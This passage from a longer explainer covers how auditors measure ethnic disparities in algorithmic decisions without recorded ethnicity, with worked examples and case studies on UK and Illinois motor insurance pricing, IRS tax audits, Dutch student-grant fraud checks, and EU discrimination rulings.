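| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 | £20 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | £38 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | £46 |

All seven published figures equal about £64 multiplied by the minority share. The researchers don't explain the calculation, but they may have applied the coefficient to one typical premium of about £360 everywhere, which would produce this pattern and understate the gap in expensive cities. The FCA's main conclusion holds either way: expected claims and the other factors account for roughly 85% to 90% of Luton's original gap.

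The FCA doesn't know what causes the rest. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds, the FCA director responsible for insurance, mentions two possible causes. Some forecasts of claims may leave out motoring convictions, and the way insurers divide up their fixed costs may also contribute. Barakov and colleagues add that insurers may charge extra where they have little data and are less sure of the risk. Most people would accept a surcharge for a driver's convictions, but fewer would accept one because an insurer has sold few policies in the neighbourhood.

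Imprecise forecasts of claims costs could also produce the gap. If the expected claims cost measures risk badly, and risk is higher in areas with more minority residents, the regression will attribute some of the effect of that risk to the minority share. This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier with the roles reversed, since ethnicity here stands in for risk.

### What the claims adjustment assumes

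Citizens Advice and the FCA found similar gaps before adjusting for risk, of £280 or more and almost £300 respectively. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the mystery shops kept the driver constant, so their gap comes from the address, while real policyholders in Luton may also differ from those elsewhere in their cars and driving records. But the two bodies reached different conclusions mainly because Citizens Advice adjusted for risk using public statistics, while the FCA used the insurers' own forecasts.

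An insurer's forecast of claims may contain the proxy that an auditor is looking for. According to the annexes, insurers may use area data bought from other companies, which could include a geodemographic classification. Suppose an insurer overestimates claims in a postcode by £50 and sets its prices equal to its forecasts. An auditor who adjusts for the forecast will find nothing wrong, because the price matches the forecast.

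To address this problem, Barakov and colleagues compared forecasts with the claims that insurers actually paid. Forecasts exceeded claims by roughly the same number of pounds in all areas except the tenth with the highest minority shares, where the excess was slightly larger, which the researchers attribute mostly to a few extreme values. As a percentage of the forecast, the excess fell as the minority share rose. When they left out policies with no recorded claim payment, actual claims rose faster with the minority share than forecasts did. These results do not suggest that insurers greatly exaggerate the risk in areas with many minority residents.

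The check was rough, however, because the claims figure was missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers could not always tell a driver who had made no claim from a gap in the records. They therefore could not rerun their regression with actual claims. Most drivers don't claim in a given year, so actuaries have methods for data with many zeros, but they need to know which zeros mean that the driver made no claim.

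Even with perfect claims data, an audit that compares areas can miss proxy effects. In the earlier example of the insurer that didn't record mileage, the prices of £440 and £530 matched average claims in the two kinds of postcode. An audit that adjusted for claims, whether forecast or actual, would find no unexplained gap, even though £50 of the £90 difference came from postcode standing in for ethnicity.

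Adjusting for claims costs is therefore a good way to test whether insurers charge more in areas with many minority residents than claims there justify. But it assumes that a careful driver should pay more because of thefts, traffic or other people's accidents nearby. The argument for charging by area is that somebody has to pay for those claims. If insurers ignored location, drivers in low-cost areas would pay more, and insurers might avoid selling in high-cost ones. The argument against is that drivers often can't choose to live somewhere with cheaper insurance, and the higher prices fall disproportionately on minorities.

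A compromise would be to adjust only for risk factors that outsiders can check, such as local crime and collision rates. The University of Bristol's *Driving up costs* reports that people in more ethnically diverse areas pay around 20%, or £180, more, and that the difference persists among areas with broadly comparable crime, collisions and deprivation. This is separate evidence for Citizens Advice's finding. But public statistics leave out some of what affects the cost of claims, such as local repair prices, so some of the remaining price difference may reflect real risk. The FCA's adjustment may instead remove some unfairness along with the risk.

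### The response in 2026

Reynolds concluded that lowering premiums in these areas would ultimately mean lowering claims costs, through action by government, industry and others. Citizens Advice has since accepted part of the FCA's case, telling Parliament's Treasury Committee in July 2026 that risk largely explained the differences in price, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026). But the charity was "disappointed that no action followed" to help people who face higher costs. It had proposed vouchers to help low-income households pay for motor insurance, but the government's motor insurance taskforce did not adopt them.

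The consumer group Which? also wrote to the committee, asking for legal restrictions on pricing factors unrelated to risk (summarised by Beyond the Vote). Such a rule could reduce only the part of Luton's price gap that claims don't explain, which is much smaller than the part they do.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker used risk measurements that did not come from the insurers' own forecasts. Their data, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, contained quotes from 34 car insurers across 923 ZIP codes in Illinois. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the ZIP codes, at least half the population was not white.

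The average quote was $482 in these minority ZIP codes and $356 in the others, a difference of about 35%. The average claims cost per insured car, which the state publishes, was only about 12% higher. Huang and Hooker then adjusted for this claims cost and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers still charged more in minority ZIP codes, by 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year.

The FCA's coefficient implies that premiums are about 11% higher in an area where 70% of residents belong to minorities than in one where 10% do, which is near the bottom of the Illinois range. But the FCA had a forecast for every policy, while Huang and Hooker's model left more than half of the variation in quotes unexplained on average. Some of the difference between the two countries may come from differences in the quality of the adjustment.

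Huang and Hooker required each insurer to show that its gap was small, instead of clearing any insurer whose gap might be due to chance. An insurer passed only if the 90% confidence interval for its gap was within 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and the interval for the ratio of prices in the two kinds of ZIP code was between 0.8 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, but 17 of them failed only the dollar limit and would have passed under the ratio limit alone, which comes from employment law.

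### The error in the standard proxy test

Huang and Hooker also ran their coefficient-shift test to see whether the weight on the state's claims cost changed when they added a variable for non-white-majority ZIP codes to the regression.

To judge whether a shift could be due to chance, an auditor divides it by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The usual method treats the two regressions as if they came from separate data:

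Standard error = √(V₁ + V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances, or squared standard errors, of the two weights. But both regressions use the same quotes, so if an unusual set of ZIP codes makes one weight too high, it will probably make the other too high as well. Most of that error cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. It is like weighing someone with and without shoes on a scale that reads a kilogram too high: both readings are wrong, but the difference still gives the weight of the shoes. The correct formula therefore subtracts the shared part:

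Standard error = √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

C is the covariance, which measures how much the two estimates vary together. For the insurer Metropolitan Property & Casualty, adding the minority indicator reduced the weight on claims cost by 12.5%. This shift is 1.34 times the standard error of 0.0245 given by the usual formula, below the 1.645 that Huang and Hooker required. The corrected standard error is 0.0021, and the shift is almost 16 times as large.

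Any two regressions on the same prices would share errors, even if the prices were partly random, so the correction matters for other audits too. Huang and Hooker instead attribute the problem to the fact that a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same details, which does invalidate some other standard formulas.

| Result of the test on claims cost | Insurers |
|---|---|
| Significant with the usual formula | 0 |
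| Significant with the corrected formula | 34 |
| Also a shift of more than 10% of the original weight | 16 |

(The paper's text twice gives the number of reclassified or identified insurers as 17, but its full results support the figures above.)

The corrected formula makes the test better at detecting a shift but doesn't make the shift easier to interpret. This regression left out the insurers' own territories and customer tiers, which could have caused the shift if they vary with ethnicity. The audit also treats claims cost in two incompatible ways, as a legitimate factor to adjust for when comparing prices and as the suspected proxy in the shift test. Adjusting for claims cost hides part of the disparity if it is an unacceptable proxy, and if it is legitimate, a shift in its weight is no reason to condemn an insurer.

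Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer. The quotes dated from 2017, but the claims data covered 2012 to 2014 and gave average losses across all insurers instead of each company's own. The insurance industry had objected to ProPublica's original analysis for a similar reason. The quotes are also for one excellent customer, and insurers may treat young drivers or people with poor credit differently.

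### From places to people

A price gap between areas can be much larger than the gap it creates between ethnic groups. Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of colour in England, and 2% of white people, lived in areas like those where its mystery shoppers got higher quotes. Suppose everyone in these areas pays £283 more than everyone elsewhere, and nothing else affects prices. On average, people of colour then pay about £74 extra (26% of £283) and white people about £6 extra (2% of £283). The gap between the groups is £68, about a quarter of the gap between the areas.

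It is also about a quarter of the £250 gap among debt clients. Prices probably rise gradually with an area's minority share, so the effect of location could be larger than this simple calculation suggests. But much of the £250 may come from differences in the clients' cars, claims records and other circumstances, most of which were held constant in the mystery shops.

White residents of expensive areas pay the higher prices too. They made up about 845,000 (31%) of the 2.7 million people in the areas that Citizens Advice identified. The charity's estimate that the penalty costs people of colour £213 million a year excludes what these white residents pay. Lowering prices for the whole postcode would help both groups, but a discount only for people of colour would require the insurer to know each customer's ethnicity.

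Comparing areas can also miss unequal treatment of neighbours. Suppose minority customers make up half of an insurer's customers in a postcode and pay £100 more than white customers with the same risk. The average premium there rises by £50, as it would if the insurer charged everyone £50 more. The mystery shops tested one way this could happen by changing names, but kept jobs and most other details constant. They could therefore miss differences between neighbours' premiums that arise because an insurer charges more for occupations common among minorities.

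People who buy insurance may also differ from their neighbours. Barakov and colleagues estimated that people from minorities held 12.4% of the policies in their data but made up 18.3% of the population. This estimate assumed that policyholders had the same ethnic mix as their area. If white residents of Luton are more likely to own cars than other residents, minorities hold a smaller share of policies there than the area figure, and the estimate would not reflect this. The researchers found similar proportions in an FCA survey, but people from minorities were also less likely to respond to that survey.

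## Audits that infer or link each person's missing ethnicity

To measure a price gap between people rather than places, an auditor has to assign each customer an ethnicity. The easiest way is to guess it from the postcode. But if the insurer also sets prices by postcode, the audit becomes circular, because the same information is used to set a customer's price and to assign their ethnicity.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers in Eastside, where 80% belong to a minority, and 100 in Westside, where 20% do. If an auditor who knows only these percentages labels everyone in Eastside as minority and everyone in Westside as majority, 80% of the labels are right.

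If the insurer prices by area, charging £120 in Eastside and £100 in Westside, minority customers pay 0.8 × £120 + 0.2 × £100 = £116 on average, and majority customers pay £104. The true gap is £12, but the auditor compares Eastside with Westside and reports £20.

If the insurer instead prices by ethnicity, charging minority customers £110 and everyone else £100 wherever they live, the true gap is £10. Average prices are £108 in Eastside and £102 in Westside, so the auditor reports a gap of £6.

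The auditor could avoid labels and count each Eastside customer as 80% minority and each Westside customer as 20% minority. With area pricing, this gives the correct gap of £12. With ethnic pricing, it gives average prices of £106.80 for minorities and £103.20 for the majority, a gap of only £3.60.

| How the insurer sets prices | True gap | Labelling by area majority | Weighting by probability |
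|---|---|---|---|
| By area | £12 | £20 | £12 |
| By ethnicity | £10 | £6 | £3.60 |

As in the first insurance example, weighting is reliable only when neighbours from different groups pay the same on average. Adjusting for area would not fix the problem with the labels, because everyone in Eastside has the same label and the auditor has nobody there to compare them with.

### Which way the error goes

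Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain when such audits report too large or too small a gap. For the weighting method, the error has a single source, the relation between price and ethnicity that remains among people with the same proxy:

Weighted gap = true gap − K ÷ [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the minority's share of all customers, and K is the average covariance between price and minority membership within an area. With ethnic pricing, K is £10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = £1.60 in both areas. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25, the method understates the gap by £1.60 / 0.25 = £6.40. If minorities paid less than their neighbours, K would be negative and the method would overstate the gap.

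Labels also exaggerate a gap when prices rise with an area's minority share, and shrink it when an insurer charges neighbours of different ethnicities different prices. The two errors can cancel out. If an insurer charged £10 extra in Eastside and another £10 to minority customers, the true gap would be £16, and the auditor's labels would also give £16. An audit method that gets the right answer for one insurer may therefore be badly wrong for another.

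The cut-off for assigning a label also affects the measured gap. Suppose the insurer that prices by area also has 100 customers in Midtown, where 55% belong to the minority and everyone pays £90. The true gap is now about £7. An auditor who labels everyone by their area's majority reports a gap of £5, while one who labels only people with at least a 75% chance of belonging to a group leaves Midtown out and reports £20.

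### Why the data give only a range

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, treats the audit as a problem of combining two datasets, one with prices and postcodes and the other with ethnicity and postcodes. Because neither dataset has both prices and ethnicity, many different price gaps between ethnic groups can fit both equally well, and no formula can determine which gap is the true one. The paper therefore calculates the narrowest range that must contain it.

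With ethnic pricing, 80 Eastside customers pay £110 and 20 pay £100, while in Westside 20 pay £110 and 80 pay £100. The auditor knows that 80 Eastside customers belong to the minority, but not whether they are the 80 who pay £110. The 20 who pay £100 in Eastside could all belong to the minority, and the 20 who pay £110 in Westside could all belong to the majority. Minority customers would then pay £106 on average and majority customers £104. The auditor can conclude only that the average gap is between £2 and £10, however many customers the insurer has.

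With area pricing, the range shrinks to a single value, because everyone in an area pays the same and the averages don't depend on which residents belong to the minority. The range also narrows when nearly all neighbours belong to one group, and is widest in mixed areas where prices vary a lot.

### Inferred and self-reported race in North Carolina

Surnames help to distinguish neighbours, but inferred race can still distort an audit. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the distortion using the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for people of the same sex and age group in the same ZIP code. The premiums were all for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so racial gaps could arise only from voters'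 ZIP codes, ages and sexes.

Xin and colleagues then used BIFSG to infer each voter's race from their names and ZIP code area, keeping only the most likely group. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters. The paper reports these differences without a unit, but they are presumably in dollars a month, since the premiums are monthly averages.

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected if labelling errors were unrelated to premiums | Inferred race |
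|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Using inferred race overstated the gap between what Black and White voters paid by 29%, although mislabelling alone should have shrunk it. About 22% of the voters labelled Black were White, and about 11% of those labelled White were Black. If mislabelled voters had paid the average for their true group, those labelled Black would have paid $2.08 more than the true White average and those labelled White $0.37 more, a gap of $1.71.

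The actual gap was twice as large because the errors followed geography. In a ZIP code with 100 more Black voters than the statewide share would predict, the method typically labelled about 22 extra people as Black. (The paper's formula reverses this subtraction, but the totals in its results fit this reading.) White voters in mostly Black ZIP codes often received the wrong label and paid the higher local premiums, which made the group labelled Black look more expensive to insure than Black voters were. The same happens with area pricing in Eastside and Westside, where random errors would have reduced the £12 gap to £7.20, but errors that follow area raised it to £20.

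Adjusting for age, sex, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the Black–White gap to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race. For the other groups, the adjusted gaps differed by less than six cents between self-reported and inferred race.

The 73.9% accuracy that the paper reports for Black voters is precision, the share of voters labelled Black who were Black. Recall, the share of Black voters the method correctly identified, is only about 65% when calculated from the same table. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as White.

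These premiums could not differ between neighbours of the same age and sex, so the study is close to a pure case of area pricing. Real insurers also use claims, occupations and cars, which could reverse the direction of the error. According to Xin and colleagues, two studies of mortgage data found that inferred race exaggerated disparities, while a study of loan approvals that judged race from photographs found that inferred race understated them.

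### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). It compares outcomes for people who live in the same area but have different surnames, and estimates the average outcome for each ethnic group that would explain the differences.

Suppose the insurer in Eastside prices by ethnicity, and that 90% of customers with one surname belong to the minority but only 30% of those with another. The auditor sees average prices of £109 and £103. If minority customers pay m and majority customers pay n, then:

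0.9m + 0.1n = 109
0.3m + 0.7n = 103

The only solution is m = £110 and n = £100, which gives the true gap of £10. BIRDiE does this statistically for thousands of surnames and areas, starting from BISG probabilities.

As Xin and colleagues explain, BIRDiE assumes that surname has no relation to the outcome among people of the same race, in the same place, who are alike on the other recorded factors. The weighting method instead assumes that race has no relation to the outcome among people with the same surname and area. That assumption rules out what an auditor may most want to find, an insurer that treats similar neighbours differently because of their ethnicity. BIRDiE's assumption is therefore usually more sensible for an audit.

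An audit that infers race from surnames can still fail. If a lender's model responds to names themselves, as the CV-screening models did, two Black applicants with different surnames may get different decisions. Surnames can also indicate differences within a broad category such as "Asian". If Indian and Filipino families have different incomes, surname will predict loan approval within that category. An auditor needs some people's actual race to check for either problem.

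### Tax audits by an agency that doesn't record race

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, does not ask taxpayers for their race or use race to choose whom to audit. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, researchers could examine its audit choices only after a presidential order in 2021 required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a team at Stanford University.

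*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, an audit rate of about 0.5%. The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black, using BIFSG or whichever of its inputs were available. They kept these probabilities instead of assigning labels, and calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways.

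One was the weighting method, and the other was the slope of a regression of audits on the probability of being Black. The slope estimates how much the audit rate would rise as that probability went from 0 to 1. In the insurance example, the probability of belonging to the minority is 0.6 higher in Eastside than in Westside, so a £6 difference in average price gives a slope estimate of £6 ÷ 0.6 = £10. The table applies both methods to four pricing rules.

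| Pricing rule | Weighted estimate | True gap | Slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 extra in Eastside | £12.00 | £12.00 | £33.33 |
| £10 extra for minorities | £3.60 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| £20 extra in Eastside and £10 extra for minorities | £15.60 | £22.00 | £43.33 |
| £20 extra in Eastside but £10 off for minorities | £8.40 | £2.00 | £23.33 |

The true gap lies between the two estimates, or equals one of them, under every rule except the last. Elzayn and colleagues proved the general condition. For tax audits, the estimates enclose the true gap if two relations have the same sign:

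- among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the relation between actually being Black and being audited
- among taxpayers of the same race, the relation between the estimated probability and being audited.

Under the last rule in the table, minority customers pay less than their neighbours, but prices still rise with an area's minority share. These two patterns have opposite signs, and both estimates are too high.

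The researchers had reasons to expect both relations to be positive. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried parents may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child. Americans with distinctively Black names also tend to be poorer than other Black Americans, and poverty can raise the chance of an audit. The researchers matched tax records to North Carolina's voter file by name and address, which gave them the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers, and found that both relations were positive in this group. The group includes only registered voters in one state whose records they could match, although they reweighted the data in some tests to resemble the whole country.

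"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which implies that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers and 0.4% of everyone else. The wider bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which need no assumption about signs, could not establish which group had the higher rate. Most of the precision therefore comes from the two extra assumptions, and the main evidence for them is the North Carolina match.

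### Why the tax gap arose

Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable tax credit for low- and middle-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues found that, among people who claimed it, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as non-Black taxpayers. The gap was much smaller among people who did not claim it. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than most other taxpayers, and earlier researchers had suspected that Black taxpayers faced more audits because they claimed the credit more often, but that would not explain the gap among claimants.

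Differences in how much tax people underreported did not explain why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. The researchers divided Earned Income Tax Credit claimants into tenths by the amount they underreported, and the IRS had audited Black claimants more often than other claimants in every tenth.

The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so Elzayn and colleagues built simulated versions. They used 71,878 audits from a research programme that selects returns at random within categories, and so includes taxpayers whom the ordinary system would not have selected. They then changed what the simulated algorithm was designed to find.

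When the algorithm targeted overclaimed refundable credits, the publicly stated aim of the main EITC programme, it selected Black claimants more often than others, but it selected them less often when it targeted the largest total amounts of unpaid tax. The people who underreported most had often hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. An algorithm that counts only overclaimed credits ignores most of what they owe. It does count credits overclaimed by breaking the rules on claiming children, which Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to do.

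The choice of target did not fully explain the gap, which was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would imply. One possible reason is that records such as those on child custody predict mistakes less well for some groups than for others. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers could not publish details of the real model.

An algorithm can produce a gap like this without reconstructing race if its target is more common in one group, so a search for proxies among its inputs could miss the main cause. In the simulations, targeting total unpaid tax found more money and selected fewer Black taxpayers, but it required more audits of business income and deductions. These cost more than most EITC audits, which are conducted by letter.

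### The Dutch checks on student grants

In the Netherlands, auditors could use official records instead of guessing ethnicity. The student finance agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to find students who claimed this grant while still living with their parents. The profile used three inputs, giving higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students, and those whose postcode was closer to their parents' postcode. DUO staff reviewed the resulting lists and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit.

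Journalists reported in 2023 that students with a migration background faced these checks unusually often. DUO had no record of students' origins, so the accounting firm PwC, in *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), treated students as the minority group if they lived in a neighbourhood with a high share of residents with a migration background. This is the same method as labelling everyone in Eastside as minority.

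Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then matched DUO's student data to its own records of where students and their parents were born. It sent back counts for 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Neither DUO nor the auditors received any individual student's origin.

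Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, analysed these counts in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). It compared students of Dutch origin with students of non-European background, broadly those who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was. The table gives its results for 2014.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background | Their chance compared with students of Dutch origin |
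|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | Not given |

(The addendum's breakdown by risk level has about 3,180 students chosen for a check instead of 2,810, but the shares are similar.)

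Two of the profile's inputs, education level and distance from the parents' home, were strong proxies for a non-European background. Students with that background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but 13.2% of those at university. They also made up over 40% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11.1% of those more than 50 kilometres away. Age worked in the opposite direction, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave older students lower scores. If DUO had deleted age because it is a protected characteristic, the ethnic gap would probably have grown.

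Staff decisions widened the gap much further. Among students whom the profile rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose someone with a non-European background as someone of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and noted that working instructions could have had this effect. For example, staff did not visit student housing, and they considered whether a student was registered at a relative's address.

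In 2019, staff chose students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin, but the profile rated them high risk 0.9 times as often, so the profile alone would have looked fair by the same measure. Many students born outside Europe had parents with no known address, so the profile put them in an "unknown" category, which lowered the group's average. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories.

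### What the linked counts could establish

The group counts were enough to measure the profile's effect almost exactly, because everyone with the same education, age band and distance band got the same score. Staff could treat students with identical scores differently, so to measure the effect of staff decisions, Statistics Netherlands had to match each student's origin to what DUO had done in that student's case.

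The counts cannot show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. Algorithm Audit attributes most of the excess in proven misuse to excessive checking. But its counts imply that about 60% of visits to these students found misuse, compared with about 16% of visits to everyone else. Checking a group more often explains why officials find more cases in it, but not why a larger share of checks find misuse. Staff may have chosen these students on stronger grounds, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits for bias, and DUO's random sample of students was too small to settle the question.

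*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used the same case to test a tool for auditing without ethnicity data. The tool repeatedly divides people into clusters by their characteristics to find those with unusual outcomes, then tests the differences on data it has not used. It divided 214,599 students into three clusters. In one, the profile had rated 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. An estimated 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

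The tool found the right students, but the test was easy because it clustered them by the same three characteristics that the profile used. It was therefore bound to recover much of the profile's rule. Identifying the cluster as ethnically distinct also required the figures from Statistics Netherlands. Such a tool can help an auditor decide where to look, as Holstege and colleagues recommend, but it does not measure a gap between ethnic groups.

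### Apology and compensation

The education ministry (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap) reported that about 26,800 students were visited between 2012 and 2023 and that misuse was found in roughly a third of cases. The minister apologised in March 2024 based on PwC's neighbourhood study. After the linked figures arrived in May, the minister told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) that the bias seemed even stronger than PwC's work had suggested, though the methods were not directly comparable. Neighbourhood labels would understate the gap if staff treated neighbours of different backgrounds differently.

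A court in Overijssel later ruled that DUO could not use its evidence against one student because the selection had been indirectly discriminatory, according to the ministry's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 people who had paid fines or returned grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. In 2026 the government accepted liability and added €2,000 in compensation for each of them, and €500 for each of about 12,000 others whom inspectors had visited but who had faced no financial consequences. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* puts the cost of this second scheme at €80 million, half of it for administration. Some students who had misused the grant will also receive money, because the discrimination made the evidence against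 them unlawful.

### Inference, linkage and surveys compared

An organisation can also ask people for their ethnicity. Xin and colleagues note that this is possible under some conditions, but that legal limits and reluctance to answer often restrict it.

A survey avoids the circularity because people's answers don't depend on their postcodes. Its main weakness is sample size. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen American taxpayers had stated their race in 2014. At the lower end of the estimates by Elzayn and colleagues, about 15 Black respondents and 37 others would have had their taxes audited. The estimated gap between the two groups' audit rates would be 0.81 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.64 points. Insurance prices are easier to survey because every customer has a price, but estimates for small minorities would still have wide margins of error.

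A lower response rate among minority customers doesn't bias the gap between groups' average premiums if those who answer are typical of their group. The gap will be wrong if customers with high premiums are more likely to answer and this tendency is stronger in one group than another, and a larger survey won't correct the error.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost in privacy | Typical error |
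|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from names and areas | A gap, or a range for it, that depends on assumptions | Nobody has to answer questions, but the auditor creates a guess about each person without asking | In North Carolina, it missed 35% of Black voters and overstated the Black–White premium gap by 29% |
| Linkage to official records | The actual gap at each stage of a decision, for everyone matched | One body must send identifiable records to another, though only counts need come back | Failed matches, rounding, and official categories that differ from ethnicity |
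| Survey | The gap among respondents, using the ethnicity they give | People can refuse, but somebody then holds their true answers | Wide margins for small groups and rare outcomes, and unrepresentative responses |

Linkage gives the strongest evidence where a trusted body already holds the information, but it has gaps. The tax researchers found a unique match for only 47% of the records they tried to link to North Carolina's voters. Statistics Netherlands records countries of birth, so it counts a student whose grandparents came from Morocco as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands, even though an official might still treat that student differently because of their surname.

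Inference and linking also work well together. Elzayn and colleagues inferred race for the whole country and used linked records from one state to test their assumptions. An insurer could similarly ask a few thousand customers for their ethnicity and check whether inferred ethnicity gives the same price gap among them as their answers do. An independent body could collect the answers, match them to prices and return only the average price for each group, so the insurer would not need to see individual answers.

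## How courts and regulators treat proxies and protected data in audits

An auditor may find that one ethnic group pays more than another. Whether the difference is unlawful depends on why the company charges those prices, whether it can justify them, and which country's law applies.

European and British law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A company discriminates directly if, because of a protected characteristic, it treats someone less favourably than it would treat another person in a comparable situation. It discriminates indirectly if it applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the company cannot show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

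Companies can rarely justify direct discrimination, although British law makes an exception for age. How a court classifies a proxy therefore determines whether accuracy is a defence. An insurer that charges Roma customers more because they are Roma cannot defend itself by proving that they claim more. If it charges more in a mainly Roma postcode, and a court accepts the postcode as a neutral rule, claims data become its best defence.

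### Electricity meters out of reach

In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a neighbourhood-based rule in *CHEZ* (C-83/14). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ had fixed all the district's meters to poles six or seven metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. In other districts it put meters at about 1.7 metres. CHEZ said it did this to prevent tampering and illegal connections in the district.

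Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court held that she could still complain of ethnic discrimination, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. Since 2024, Britain's Equality Act has had a similar rule for indirect discrimination. White residents of a postcode where insurance is expensive might therefore also have a claim, if the insurer's pricing discriminates against their neighbours.

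The Court said that CHEZ had discriminated directly if it introduced or kept the policy for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. It left that decision to the Bulgarian court but listed evidence pointing to direct discrimination. CHEZ had said in other proceedings that Roma people were mainly responsible for tampering. It had produced no evidence of tampering in this district, saying that the problem was common knowledge. It had also raised everybody's meter, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. In statistical terms, CHEZ committed the ecological fallacy by treating each resident as a suspect because of what it believed about the area.

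If the Bulgarian court found no direct discrimination, it still had to consider indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud and keeping the network safe were legitimate aims. But CHEZ could not justify the policy if a less restrictive measure would work, or if the harm to residents was excessive. That harm included the stigma of the high meters and the difficulty of checking a bill.

Using postcodes can lead to direct or indirect discrimination. If an insurer raises prices in a district because of who lives there, the *CHEZ* reasoning points to direct discrimination. A court is more likely to ask whether the increase is justified if the insurer based it on past claims.

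### Public housing in Denmark

The company's rule in *CHEZ* did not mention ethnicity. A Danish housing law comes closer, because it classifies large public housing areas by four social measures (employment, crime, education and income) and by the share of residents who are "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries".

| Area's social problems | Non-Western share of residents | Classification |
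|---|---|---|
| Fails at least two of the four measures | 50% or less | Vulnerable residential area |
| Fails at least two of the four measures | More than 50% | Parallel society |
| Same, for five years running | More than 50% | Transformation area |

The landlord of a transformation area must plan to reduce family public housing to 40% of all homes there by 2030. It can sell, demolish or convert homes, which may mean ending tenants' leases. Tenants in Slagelse and in Mjølnerparken, a Copenhagen estate, challenged the law.

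Two areas could have identical employment, crime, education and income, and only the one with more non-Western residents would face these measures. This comparison works like an audit that changes one input and observes the decision, except that here the decision rule was already public in the legislation. It was harder to determine whether "non-Western" describes ethnic origin. The category covers people from many countries who share no single language, religion or culture, and the Court had held in an earlier case that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin.

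Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court in February 2025 that the law discriminated directly. In her view, a law can divide people by ethnicity even if the group it disadvantages is ethnically mixed. The Court ruled more cautiously in December 2025 (C-417/23) that the law might discriminate directly, or indirectly if the criterion proved to be neutral, and returned the case to the Danish court to decide. Promoting integration could be a legitimate aim for an indirectly discriminatory rule, but Denmark would have to show that the measures were proportionate, taking into account their effect on people's homes.

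### Can a learned proxy discriminate directly?

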